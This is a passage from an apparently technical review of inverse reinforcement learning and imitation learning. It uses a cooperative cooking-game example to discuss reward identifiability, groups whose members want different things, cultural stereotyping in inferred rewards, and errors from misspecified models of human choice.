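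The predicted effect of a percentage change in reward can depend on which reward was inferred, even when the dynamics stay the same. In the table's last row, halving the penalty for the act under A makes sharing more common, while halving the reward for it under B makes sharing less common. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found such a reversal with real data on US farmland. They started from a 2013 model by Scott in which owners decide each year whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. Scott had set some of the switching costs to zero for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices to estimate how much owners expected their land to earn, and rejected the zeros on this evidence. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the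 cost of replanting, which a tax on fertiliser might cause.

They also show that if a designer replaces all of one group's rewards with another group's, and both groups face the same dynamics, the prediction is identified, though it is just the second group's behaviour. If the designer replaces the rewards for only one action, the prediction is not identified. This is a reason for caution about the onion study's comparison of how much each cultural group values the other chef having an onion. The recordings alone don't determine such a component of the reward, so the numbers also depend on the assumptions used to separate it from the rest.

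Shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so van der Laan and colleagues can use the log-policy reward to compare policies by the group's own standards. They also derive confidence intervals for these comparisons. In the bridge example, always sharing is worth 1 more than never sharing under A, B and C. The comparisons hold only under the original dynamics and discount factor.

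When a prediction is not identified, a designer can report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues give methods for calculating the smallest interval that the data and assumptions allow in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*. If the designer assumes only that $x$ is between 0 and 2, sharing after the bridge breaks is between 27% and 73%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting either figure alone, and its width shows how useful another kind of evidence would be.

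### Recording people under different dynamics

The most direct evidence comes from watching the same people in more than one environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces ambiguity about the reward. Cao and colleagues (2021) and Rolland and colleagues (2022) studied noisily rational demonstrators whose action probabilities are known exactly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results as showing that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if their dynamics differ enough.

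The shaping formula implies that a reward that fits in both environments must differ from the true reward by a shaping term in each. Because the reward is the same in both, the two terms must be equal for every state and action, even though they use different dynamics. If the dynamics differ enough, the terms can only be equal if they add the same constant everywhere.

How much the kitchen must change depends partly on how much data the designer can collect. Suppose players know that the bridge now works only half the time. Sharing is worth 0 under A and 1 under B, so A predicts that players share 50% of the time and B predicts 73%. About 20 recorded decisions would usually be enough to tell A from B. If the bridge works 95% of the time, the predictions are 71% and 73%, and the designer would need about 2,000 decisions. In principle both kitchens reveal $x$, but only the first does so with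 a reasonable amount of data.

Villin and colleagues propose an algorithm for choosing which of the available environments to record demonstrations in. It first records demonstrations in each one to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward still uncertain. They prove that the error in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In any other environment, there may be a further error that no number of demonstrations removes, because some parts of the reward may matter there but have no effect on behaviour in any available environment.

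The researchers tested this on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations and measured its worst result across 1,000 environments it had not seen. The score was the agent's shortfall from the best possible value under the true reward, counting the bonus for randomness. Only the demonstrator's own policy for an environment has no shortfall, so the score also reflects how faithfully the agent reproduces the demonstrator. One column is for lists of ten environments that differed from one another to a similar degree, and the other is for lists of ten that differed unevenly.

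| Method | Environments recorded | Shortfall × 100, similar differences | Shortfall × 100, uneven differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRL, most informative environment each time | Up to ten | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | Ten | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Supervised imitation | One | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | One | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL, replanning with its learned reward | One | 26.6 | 96.1 |

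With recordings from one environment, the cloned policy did better than IRL in both columns. An incorrect model of choice cannot explain this result, because the demonstrators were simulated and chose exactly as the model assumed. The reward function could take any value for each state and action, so nothing reduced the shaping ambiguity. IRL probably did worse because replanning used the arbitrary potential in the inferred reward, while the cloned policy had no such potential.

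With recordings from several environments, IRL did far better than cloning from one environment when the differences between environments were similar. When the differences were uneven, cycling through the list of environments barely improved on cloning, and choosing environments well accounted for most of the gain. But these rows don't compare the methods on equal terms, because the cloned policy saw only one environment. A method that trained a single policy to imitate demonstrations from several environments scored 4.9 and 24.5. The researchers didn't test a cloned policy that takes the dynamics as an input, which would be the fairest comparison.

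In a second test, the demonstrator walked through mazes, chosen from a set of 100, towards three goals of different value. Without the initial round of recordings, choosing the most informative maze each time gave as good a result after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn gave after 100. The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. In these mazes the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that none of the other squares was worth more than the rest. A kitchen with a visibly broken bridge would be useful for the same reason. If people still leave onions there, helping the other chef make soup was not their only reason for sharing.

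## What happens when members of the group differ?

So far, each inferred reward has described a whole group, as if all its members wanted the same things. When members want different things, pooling their recordings harms both imitation learning and IRL, and can harm IRL more.

Suppose half the players in a group value sharing an onion 5 units more than keeping it, and the other half value sharing it 5 units less. With $\sigma = 1$, the first half share on 99.3% of trips and the second half on 0.7%, so the pooled sharing rate is 50%.

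A policy cloned from the pooled trips also shares half the time. But if it chooses independently on each trip, it will share on all ten trips in only one of every 1,024 runs, whereas 47% of the real players do so. The policy matches the frequency of each action in the group, but its runs don't resemble those of any member. Adding the player's past trips to the input fixes this. The policy then shares on half of first trips and, after sharing once, shares again 98.7% of the time.

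IRL with a single reward can fit a rate of 50% only by making sharing and keeping equally valuable. The result describes people who don't care either way, although every member has a strong preference. This matters once sharing becomes costlier:

| Extra cost of sharing | Actual sharing | Prediction from one pooled reward | Prediction from the cloned policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
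| 1 | 49% | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 44% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 7 | 6% | 0.1% | 50% |

A cost of 1 changes almost nobody's decision, but it would change many people's decisions if they were indifferent. The inferred reward therefore generalises worse than the copy for small changes. The two are about equally wrong at a cost of 5. Above that, the reward does better because most of the keen sharers have stopped sharing.

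A pooled reward can also predict badly when the split is uneven. If 90% of players are keen sharers and 10% are not, the pooled sharing rate is 89%. If the cost of sharing then rises by 3, the pooled reward predicts a rate of 30%, but the true rate is 79%.

Recording the group in a second environment helped with the shaping ambiguity, but it does not make a single reward adequate for a group whose members differ. Suppose the designer also records the evenly split group at a cost of 1 and sees sharing fall from 50% to 49%. A single reward with an adjustable weight on cost will fit both rates if it assumes that cost barely affects people. It will then predict 45% sharing at a cost of 7, but the true rate is 6%.

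### One reward for each type

A better model gives each type of player its own reward. The difficulty is that the recordings don't come labelled by type. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, dealt with this by sorting the demonstrations and inferring the rewards at the same time. The designer picks a number of types $K$, and the algorithm then works as follows:

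1. Guess a reward $\theta_j$ for each type $j$, and the fraction $\rho_j$ of demonstrations that come from it.
2. For each demonstration $i$, calculate the probability that it came from type $j$:

$$z_{ij} \propto \rho_j \prod_{(s,a)\in i} \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s)$$

3. Run IRL once for each type, counting each demonstration in proportion to $z_{ij}$. Set $\rho_j$ to the average of $z_{ij}$.
4. Return to step 2 until the answers settle.

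This is a form of *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is missing.

Suppose we have three trips from each player in the evenly split group, and start by guessing that sharing is worth +1 to one type and −1 to the other. A player who shared on all three trips has a 95% probability of belonging to the first type, and one who shared on two has a 73% probability. Refitting the rewards with these weights moves the guesses to ±2.8. The next two rounds move them to ±4.9 and ±5.0, after which the model correctly predicts 49% sharing at a cost of 1.

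The algorithm's result depends on the starting guess. If both rewards start at 0, every player looks equally likely to be of either type, so both refits return 0 and the algorithm stops at the pooled answer.

Identifying differences between members also requires several choices from the same person. With one trip per player, a group split between two strong preferences and a group of indifferent people produce the same data. Oliveira and colleagues cut their kitchen recordings into traces that each covered one onion. Clustering those traces without knowing who produced them would mostly group them by whether the onion was shared or cooked, rather than by how generous the player was.

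Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway, where one person drove in four styles that differed in whether the driver avoided collisions and cared about staying on the road. The agent then saw a new drive in one of these styles and had to drive in a way that scored well under that style's reward. Clustering the earlier drives worked better than learning from the new drive alone or pooling all the drives as if the driver had only one purpose.

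Their agent chooses actions by averaging the types' rewards, weighted by how probable each type is given the new drive. This is the best way to score well on an uncertain reward, but it can make opposite preferences cancel out again. For a newcomer to the kitchen who hasn't acted yet, +5 and −5 average to 0. An agent meant to stand in for a member of the group should instead draw one type at random and keep it for the whole run.

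One person drove in all four styles, so a type isn't necessarily a kind of person. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) describes people sorting onions, who sometimes picked up a few to inspect them and sometimes rolled them without lifting them, which was faster but less accurate. If a player changes purpose halfway through a round, a model that gives each round a single type will be wrong about part of it.

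### How many types are there?

A designer rarely knows the number of types, $K$. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, infer it from the data. Under their prior, a Dirichlet process, the probability that a demonstration joins an existing type is proportional to the number of demonstrations that type already has, and there is always some chance that it starts a new type. If nine demonstrations are split six and three, and the weight on a new type is 1, the tenth joins the larger type with probability 0.6, the smaller with 0.3 and a new one with 0.1, before the algorithm uses the content of that demonstration.

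The algorithm then goes through the demonstrations repeatedly, proposing a type for each one. It is more likely to accept a proposal if that type's reward explains the demonstration well. It also adjusts each type's reward in small, partly random steps. This produces a large sample of plausible groupings and rewards instead of a single answer.

Choi and Kim compared this with the EM method using three artificial drivers and three short demonstrations from each. The shortfall is how much of a driver's own reward an agent loses by acting on the inferred reward.

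| Method | Average shortfall | Average number of types found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate reward for each demonstration | 0.52 | Not applicable |
| EM with at most three types | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM with at most six types | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Number of types set by the data | 0.35 | 3.3 |

EM did worst when the designer gave it the correct number of driver types. It often settled on a poor solution that grouped different types of drivers together, which hurt performance far more than having little data for each reward. A designer who is unsure how many types there are is therefore probably better off allowing too many than too few.

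In a second test, four people with different playing styles each played *Mario Bros.* three times. Choi and Kim's method misplaced one of the twelve games, grouping a coin collector's game with the expert's, and split one player's games between two types. The reward it inferred for the coin collectors was positive for coins and negative for killing enemies, which matched how they played.

### Rules that everyone follows

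People who want different things may still obey the same rules. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to separate shared rules from differing preferences. The method clusters demonstrations and infers a reward for each type, as above. It then tests whether forbidding a state that nobody visited would make the recorded behaviour more probable. Forbidding a state can do this because it removes paths nobody took and leaves more probability for the remaining paths. The method first adds the prohibition that raises the probability most, and it stops adding prohibitions when the gain becomes small.

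The distinction affects transfer because a large enough bonus should persuade players to use a counter they avoid because they dislike it, but no bonus will get them to use one the rules forbid.

Shah and colleagues simulated walkers on a small grid, half of whom preferred grass and half rocks, with water that none could cross. Their method's error in mapping the forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume everyone has the same aims. However, little of this improvement came from modelling the two types of walker. In a further test over 50 sets of demonstrations, the error averaged 0.023 when the method modelled two types and 0.027 when it modelled one, a difference much smaller than the variation between sets. The method also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because no walker had happened to go there. In a cultural group, it could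 wrongly treat something as taboo when nobody has had reason to do it.

Members may also want the same thing and differ only in skill. A clustering method that explains every difference by a different reward would then wrongly assign different aims to the less skilled members. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead assume that the designer can set an upper bound on how far each person falls short of the best behaviour. They keep only the rewards under which everyone stays within their bound. They also construct cases where this method recovers the shared aim almost exactly but a single maximum-entropy fit retains a fixed error, even when it allows for a different level of inconsistency in each person.

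### Imitation with a hidden type

Supervised and adversarial imitation can also use types. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, c)$, where $c$ is a hidden type that the agent draws at the start of a run and keeps until the end. In the two-type kitchen, an agent with this policy shares on nearly every trip under one value of $c$ and almost never under the other.

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) adds a hidden type, $c$, to GAIL, the method that trains a policy against a classifier. The policy could learn to act the same way whatever the value of $c$, so *InfoGAIL* also trains a second network to predict $c$ from the agent's states and actions, and rewards the policy when the prediction is right. This pushes the policy to behave differently for different values of $c$, while the classifier keeps each behaviour close to something people did.

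The researchers tested InfoGAIL in a driving simulator with 80 human demonstrations of overtaking, some on the left and some on the right. Plain GAIL overtook on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once it was past the other car. It had matched many of the individual states and actions from both manoeuvres without completing either as a person would. InfoGAIL learned two separate manoeuvres. Without any labels, its second network correctly sorted 81.9% of the human state-action pairs into left and right, compared with 50% by chance and 90.8% for a network trained with labels. The researchers had to specify in advance that there were two types of overtaking and that they were equally common.

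How long the agent keeps its type matters. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) describes cloned policies with a hidden variable whose distribution depends on the current state and which can represent the choice between left and right. But if the agent redraws this variable at every step, it may share readily on one trip and refuse on the next, as with the plain cloned policy.

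A newer method uses a description in words as the hidden variable. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) used a vision-language model to describe what was distinctive about each demonstration. They trained a smaller network to produce similar descriptions from recent play, and the cloned policy took the current description as an input. The agent updates the description only at intervals, so its style persists for a while. A designer can also steer the agent by supplying a description.

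In a task where people had used a robot to align a box, the version tuned for variety scored 0.61 on a measure of behavioural diversity, against 0.47 for plain cloning, and succeeded slightly more often. A version tuned for success was less varied than plain cloning. Replacing the descriptions with random vectors still gave better results than plain cloning, so the descriptions account for only part of the improvement. In one *Overcooked* kitchen, playing with a program that stood in for a human, the method raised the pair's score from 116 to 152, though this score measures performance, not resemblance to people.

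None of these policies has learned how a type will respond to a new cost. Adding a hidden type to the policy changes the copied rate for keen sharers from 50% to 99%, but the policy still predicts 99% when sharing costs 7 more. Predicting large changes in a group with several types requires a separate reward for each type and planning with that reward.

### Fewer data for each type

Splitting a group into types leaves less evidence about each type. Choi and Kim found that with only a few demonstrations per type, clustering did about as well as fitting each demonstration separately, because there was too little information to group the demonstrations correctly.

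Strong preferences make the shortage worse. Suppose a player shares on all ten recorded trips. The probability of this is 62% if sharing is worth 3 more than keeping to that player, 94% if it is worth 5 more and over 99% if it is worth 10 more, so the recordings are little help in telling these values apart. But if sharing then becomes worth 5 less, the player would share 12%, 50% or 99% of the time, respectively. Only the rare refusals, or recordings made when sharing is worth less, can show how strong the preference is.

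Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, tested types on real students using a tutoring program for probability. At each point, they chose whether to solve a problem alone, study a worked solution or share the work with the program. Islam's method clusters students by their apparent aims but learns each cluster's policy directly, so it predicts choices without replanning. With four clusters, it predicted 79.5% of choices correctly, compared with 73.7% for a single policy. When Islam trained it on 24 students from one year and tested it on 29 from the next, the figures were 74.5% and 66.9%, which suggests that the types were not specific to the first class.

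The four clusters had 25, 13, 11 and 4 students, so one policy was based mainly on four people. On hospital records, using types improved results on every measure in the largest dataset but gave mixed results in two smaller ones. Islam attributes the mixed results to the smaller datasets' size.

The clusters also showed no significant differences in test scores, learning gains or time spent. This may be partly because Islam had kept only 53 of the 128 students, all with good results.

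### When the label is a culture

Types found from behaviour may not match the labels a designer used to recruit people. Suppose 60% of culture A and 40% of culture B are keen sharers, and everyone else almost never shares. IRL with one reward per culture estimates the value of sharing at +0.4 for members of A and −0.4 for members of B. The difference between the averages is real, but no individual in either culture has a value close to 0.4 or −0.4.

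Using such an average to predict the total number of onions that A's members share does no harm while conditions stay the same, but applying it to one member is stereotyping. An agent that treats everyone from A as a keen sharer misjudges 40% of them. Real group differences can be even less informative about individuals. If sharing in the onion study had followed two bell curves of equal width, a random Latino participant would have shared more than a random White participant only about 61% of the time.

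Briefly watching someone play reveals far more about their type than knowing their group does. Before any play, the probability that someone is a keen sharer is 60% for a member of A and 40% for a member of B. After they share one onion, it is over 99% for the member of A and 99% for the member of B. An agent can therefore start from the group's mix of types and update its estimate as it watches. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) does this in a modified *Overcooked*. Its agent learns a set of partner strategies in advance, estimates which one a new partner is using, and revises the estimate during play. The agent outperformed existing agents when paired with unfamiliar partners, including people.

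Prejudice can be part of a group's behaviour, so sorting members into better types doesn't remove it. Suppose players in the same circumstances share with one kind of partner 73% of the time and with another kind 50% of the time, only because of who the partner is. A cloned policy that receives the partner's identity as an input copies both rates. Leaving the identity out may not help if a name or style of play reveals it.

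IRL represents the same gap as a value of 1 for helping the first kind of partner and 0 for helping the second. This can spread the prejudice further than copying does. In the donation task, an agent given these values will support a poor partner of the first kind and let one of the second kind run out of money, although nobody recorded the group doing that.

An explicit value is at least easier to find and change. The designer could set both values to 1, and the agent would share 73% of the time with everyone. But IRL can infer a prejudice that doesn't exist. If partners of the second kind usually stood further from the bridge, and the reward has no feature for distance, IRL will attribute the effect of the longer walk to lower regard for them. Correcting a real prejudice makes the agent fairer but less accurate as a model of the group, so a designer may need one version to predict people's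 behaviour and another to act on their behalf.

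## What if people do not choose as the model assumes?

IRL usually assumes that people are noisily rational, know the dynamics and weigh every later consequence. If people choose in some other way, IRL still returns a reward, but the wrong assumption introduces errors into it. Reward ambiguity is a separate problem, because it remains even when the choice model is correct.

### Four ways to misread a sharing rate

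Suppose a group gives away an onion on 20% of the partner's calls. Under the standard model with $\sigma = 1$, this rate implies that sharing is worth 1.39 less than keeping. The players therefore look mildly selfish, but other explanations would produce the same rate.

Most of the players may not know that the bridge exists. Suppose every player values sharing 2 more than keeping, so those who know about the bridge share 88% of the time, but only 23% know about it. The group then shares on 20% of calls. A player who has never noticed the bridge never shares, and looks selfish to a designer who assumes that everyone knows the layout. The designer should instead compute the player's plan using the dynamics the player believes in, where no action gets an onion to the partner. But the designer can't tell from the recordings whether someone who never shares is selfish or just doesn't know about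 the bridge.

The players may not look far enough ahead. Suppose sharing immediately loses a player time worth 1.39 and brings a benefit worth 3.39 when the partner's soup comes out. Players who look only a few seconds ahead consider only the lost time and share 20% of the time. The same person may also plan carefully in a quiet kitchen but think only one step ahead when time is running out.

They may share on one call in five out of habit, whatever it costs or achieves. Or they may follow a rule, such as giving one onion per round to a partner who calls five times. (A rule can also depend on the other person's need, as in the Maasai osotua games.)

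The table gives each group's sharing rate after four changes to the game, ignoring discounting. In the second change, the soup cooks so fast that even short-sighted players take it into account.

| Why the group shares on 20% of calls | A sign points out the bridge | The soup cooks faster | Sharing costs 1 more | The partner calls twice as often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It weighs costs as the model assumes | 20% | 20% | 8% | 20% |
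| Most players don't know about the bridge | 88% | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| Players look only a few seconds ahead | 20% | 88% | 8% | 20% |
| Habit | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A rule of one onion per round | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

An IRL agent with the standard model predicts the first row for every group.

People can also change their minds as an unpleasant task gets closer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30. The person discounts *hyperbolically*, so a reward $t$ steps away has the weight $1/(1+t)$. At home, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so the person leaves without exercising. Plans don't reverse like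 this under exponential discounting, with weights of $\beta^t$ as before. Under a model that assumes exponential discounting, the purchase would therefore imply that the person gets something out of a membership they don't use.

### Can behaviour separate values from irrationality?

One remedy is to infer the way people choose along with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle both. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which is whatever turns that reward into a policy, with all the person's biases included. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For a player who keeps giving onions away, three readings always fit:

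- The player wants nothing and simply follows this policy.
- The player looks one step ahead and gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and 0 for anything else.
- The player looks one step ahead, has the opposite reward, and always picks the worst action.

Scientists normally reject such readings because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. A planner and reward that fit the behaviour determine the policy, so their program can't be much shorter than the policy's own. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three absurd readings, so these are close to the shortest possible. A realistic reading needs more information because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each bias is. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost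 nothing to the length, so simplicity is no help in telling a plausible set of values from its exact opposite.

The proof covers only the absurd readings. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments that realistic readings are longer, and call this claim a conjecture. They also don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, accept the impossibility result but argue that the necessary assumptions can be much weaker than perfect rationality.

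A modest assumption would be that people take the action that is best for them, given their beliefs, more often than any other. This rules out a player who wants nothing and a player who always picks the worst action, but not a player who is rewarded for doing exactly what they do. Ruling out that last case also requires restricting the reward, for example by assuming that it depends only on the state.

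The assumption also leaves more than one sensible reading of some behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Alice is rational in both cases, but her reward in one is the negative of her reward in the other. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, though interpreting that also takes assumptions about her. So the reply gives us grounds to reject the absurd readings, but not to decide whether a player is selfish or has missed the bridge.

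Some of this doesn't matter for an agent that only has to reproduce behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, points out that two physical theories with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction. The same is true of a reward and planner and their exact opposites, although an agent built to help Alice would do opposite things under the two pairs. The other readings do matter for prediction when a designer has recordings from only one kitchen. After the bridge breaks, a player who follows a policy will carry on, but one who wants the partner to have onions may stop.

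Assumptions about motives may also differ between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A designer who judges another culture's play by their own idea of a sensible choice could therefore build that idea into the reward.

### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far people can depart from an assumed model before IRL goes wrong, given unlimited data. They first count an error as harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one.

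By that standard, a model in which people always take the best action tolerates no error. The 2007 softmax rule of Ramachandran and Amir tolerates a lot, because people only need to choose the best action in each state more often than any other. The soft Bellman model is somewhere in between. If the designer wants the reward to rank every policy correctly, and not only to identify the best, a wrong $\sigma$ is the only harmless error for the softmax and soft Bellman models.

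"Harmless" has a narrow meaning here. Suppose sharing is worth 1 more than keeping, but players share 55% of the time instead of the 73% the model expects. IRL then infers a difference of only 0.2. An agent that takes the best action will still correctly share. But if the value of sharing falls by 0.5, sharing is still worth 0.5 more than keeping to the players, while the inferred difference becomes −0.3, so the agent will keep. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the model will predict how often people share, which an agent needs to reproduce their behaviour.

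If the designer is wrong about the dynamics or the discount factor $\beta$ that people plan with, the guarantee fails for almost any natural choice model. The unknown bridge is an error of this kind. The result for $\beta$ surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers usually pick its value somewhat arbitrarily. They expect a nearly correct value to give a similar policy, but did not prove it.

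Their later work on the gym example shows that knowing how people discount may not be enough either. In almost any environment where every run ends, some rewards that fit a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour have different best policies for an exponential discounter, unless both discounters give the next step the same weight. This is a serious obstacle to building an agent that pursues people's goals more consistently than they do. An agent that reproduces people's behaviour can discount as they do, and any reward that fits will then produce that behaviour in the original environment.

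### How much damage a small error does

No model of people will be exactly right, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that even a nearly correct one can lead to a badly wrong reward. When actions are continuous, for any set of recordings there is a possible person who chooses almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose inferred reward is far from their real one. The construction is contrived, since it makes exactly the recorded actions more likely without doing the same for very similar actions.

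They also proved a more encouraging result. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward weights and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average divergence between people's action probabilities and the model's, in the states people visit. The number $c$ measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the weights change, and the proof requires it to be above zero. Cutting the divergence to a quarter then halves the typical error that the bound allows.

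The bound is weaker when $c$ is smaller. For a single decision to share or keep, made with probability $p$ of sharing, $c$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ among the rewards the designer considers. If those rewards all imply sharing rates between 20% and 80%, the factor $2/c$ is 12.5. If they allow rates up to 99.9%, it is about 2,000. The bound is therefore weakest for strong preferences, which are hard to infer even with the right model.

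Hong and colleagues tested the bound on simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or who cared too little about later rewards. They also recorded ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. In all these tests, the reward error shrank as the model came closer to people's actual behaviour.

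Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. This is compatible with the finding of Hong and colleagues, who assume that the data would identify the reward if the model were right, and whose tests each had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. A neural network that can give any reward to any state leaves far more room for error.

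The type of irrationality probably matters more than its exact degree. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that wrongly assuming noisy rationality greatly harmed inference in random decision problems and in a driving simulation. But in many cases, identifying the type of irrationality was enough. A model that correctly assumed people were short-sighted, but got the degree wrong, still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

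### Learning how people fall short

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers a single reward and how far ahead people look in each state. It trains several policies on the same reward, each of which adds up the reward over a different number of steps, such as 2, 3, 5 or 10, and uses a rough estimate for any reward after that. Another network then sets how much weight each policy gets in the current state.

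They tested this on people crossing a simulated road and overtaking on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the person's in episodes not used for training.

| Method | Road crossing, 52 people | Highway, 47 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL, one planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| IRL, depth can differ between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
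| IRL, depth can differ between states | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Supervised imitation | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary from state to state clearly improved IRL, but the cloned policy still predicted individual actions best. When the agents acted for themselves, the new method came slightly closer to people's success rates. Its average gap was 17.8 percentage points on the road, compared with 19.0 for the cloned policy, and 11.9 on the highway, compared with 14.1. The held-out episodes used new street maps and traffic but the same tasks, so they don't show whether the inferred foresight would transfer to other tasks. The method also may not measure foresight, because the network that weights the policies learns by making the recorded actions probable, much as a cloned policy does. On the highway, estimates of how people's foresight shifted near another car agreed only weakly between training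 runs. A good test, suggested by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, would be to put the same people under time pressure and see whether the inferred foresight falls.

A method described earlier, from Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, handles false beliefs by combining demonstrations from people who know different things. They tested it on a grid with 20 portals that worked as shortcuts, similar to the kitchen with an unknown bridge. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal and walked as if the others did not exist. The researchers measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward. With one demonstrator, the shortfall was 0.389 for their method and 0.564 for maximum-entropy IRL. With all 20, the shortfalls were 0.043 and 0.550. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved because it treated the long detours as evidence of what people wanted.

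A designer may not know the upper bounds that the method needs. The method also recovers what people would do if they knew about every portal, so to reproduce the group's actual behaviour, the designer would still have to model which portals each person knows about.

Jarrett and colleagues offer a more general framework, in which a designer fixes some parts of the choice model and infers others, such as biased beliefs or reluctance to depart from a default policy. The default policy is a natural way to represent habit. In a one-step decision, a person who trades reward against departures from a default $\tilde\pi$ chooses with probabilities

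$$\pi(a) \propto \tilde\pi(a)\,\exp\big(r(a)/\alpha\big),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how strong the habit is. Suppose the default is to share 20% of the time and sharing then comes to cost 1. Sharing falls to 8% if $\alpha$ is 1, but only to 17% if $\alpha$ is 5. As with the penalty for a step, recordings at a single cost can't determine $\alpha$.

Asking people is sometimes easier than inferring their limitations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about it or may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot looks for features that vary like this, names the one it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this raised the quality of the learned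 behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without naming a feature lowered it by 0.018. The effect is small, and the researchers had told participants in advance that all the features mattered. Prompted demonstrations also show what people do when they are paying attention, which may differ from how the group normally behaves.

### What copying avoids and what it leaves open

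Supervised imitation doesn't rely on a theory of why people act, so a wrong theory can't distort its predictions. Given enough data, a cloned policy shares on 20% of calls in each of the five groups, whether ignorance, habit or a rule explains that rate. This is an advantage within the recorded conditions, and it probably helps explain why the cloned policy predicted the most actions on the road and the highway.

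The same policy predicts 20% after every change in the table. That is correct for the group with the habit, but nothing in the policy identifies that group. Some patterns in its data depend on people not having seen the bridge and would disappear once someone put up a sign. Others depend on a slow pot, a low cost or the number of calls. The policy stores all these patterns as action probabilities, so a designer can't tell from it which ones would last.

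IRL's predictions about which regularities will last depend partly on the choice model. With the standard model, it predicts that all five groups will respond to the higher cost and none to the sign. A designer could test the prediction about the sign by recording a few rounds with it up. If sharing jumps, many players had not known about the bridge, and both the cloned policy and the inferred reward need correcting.

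## What happens when people respond to one another?

In most of the examples so far, the other chef's behaviour was fixed. Real partners adjust to each other, so a policy or reward that is accurate for one team may fail in another.

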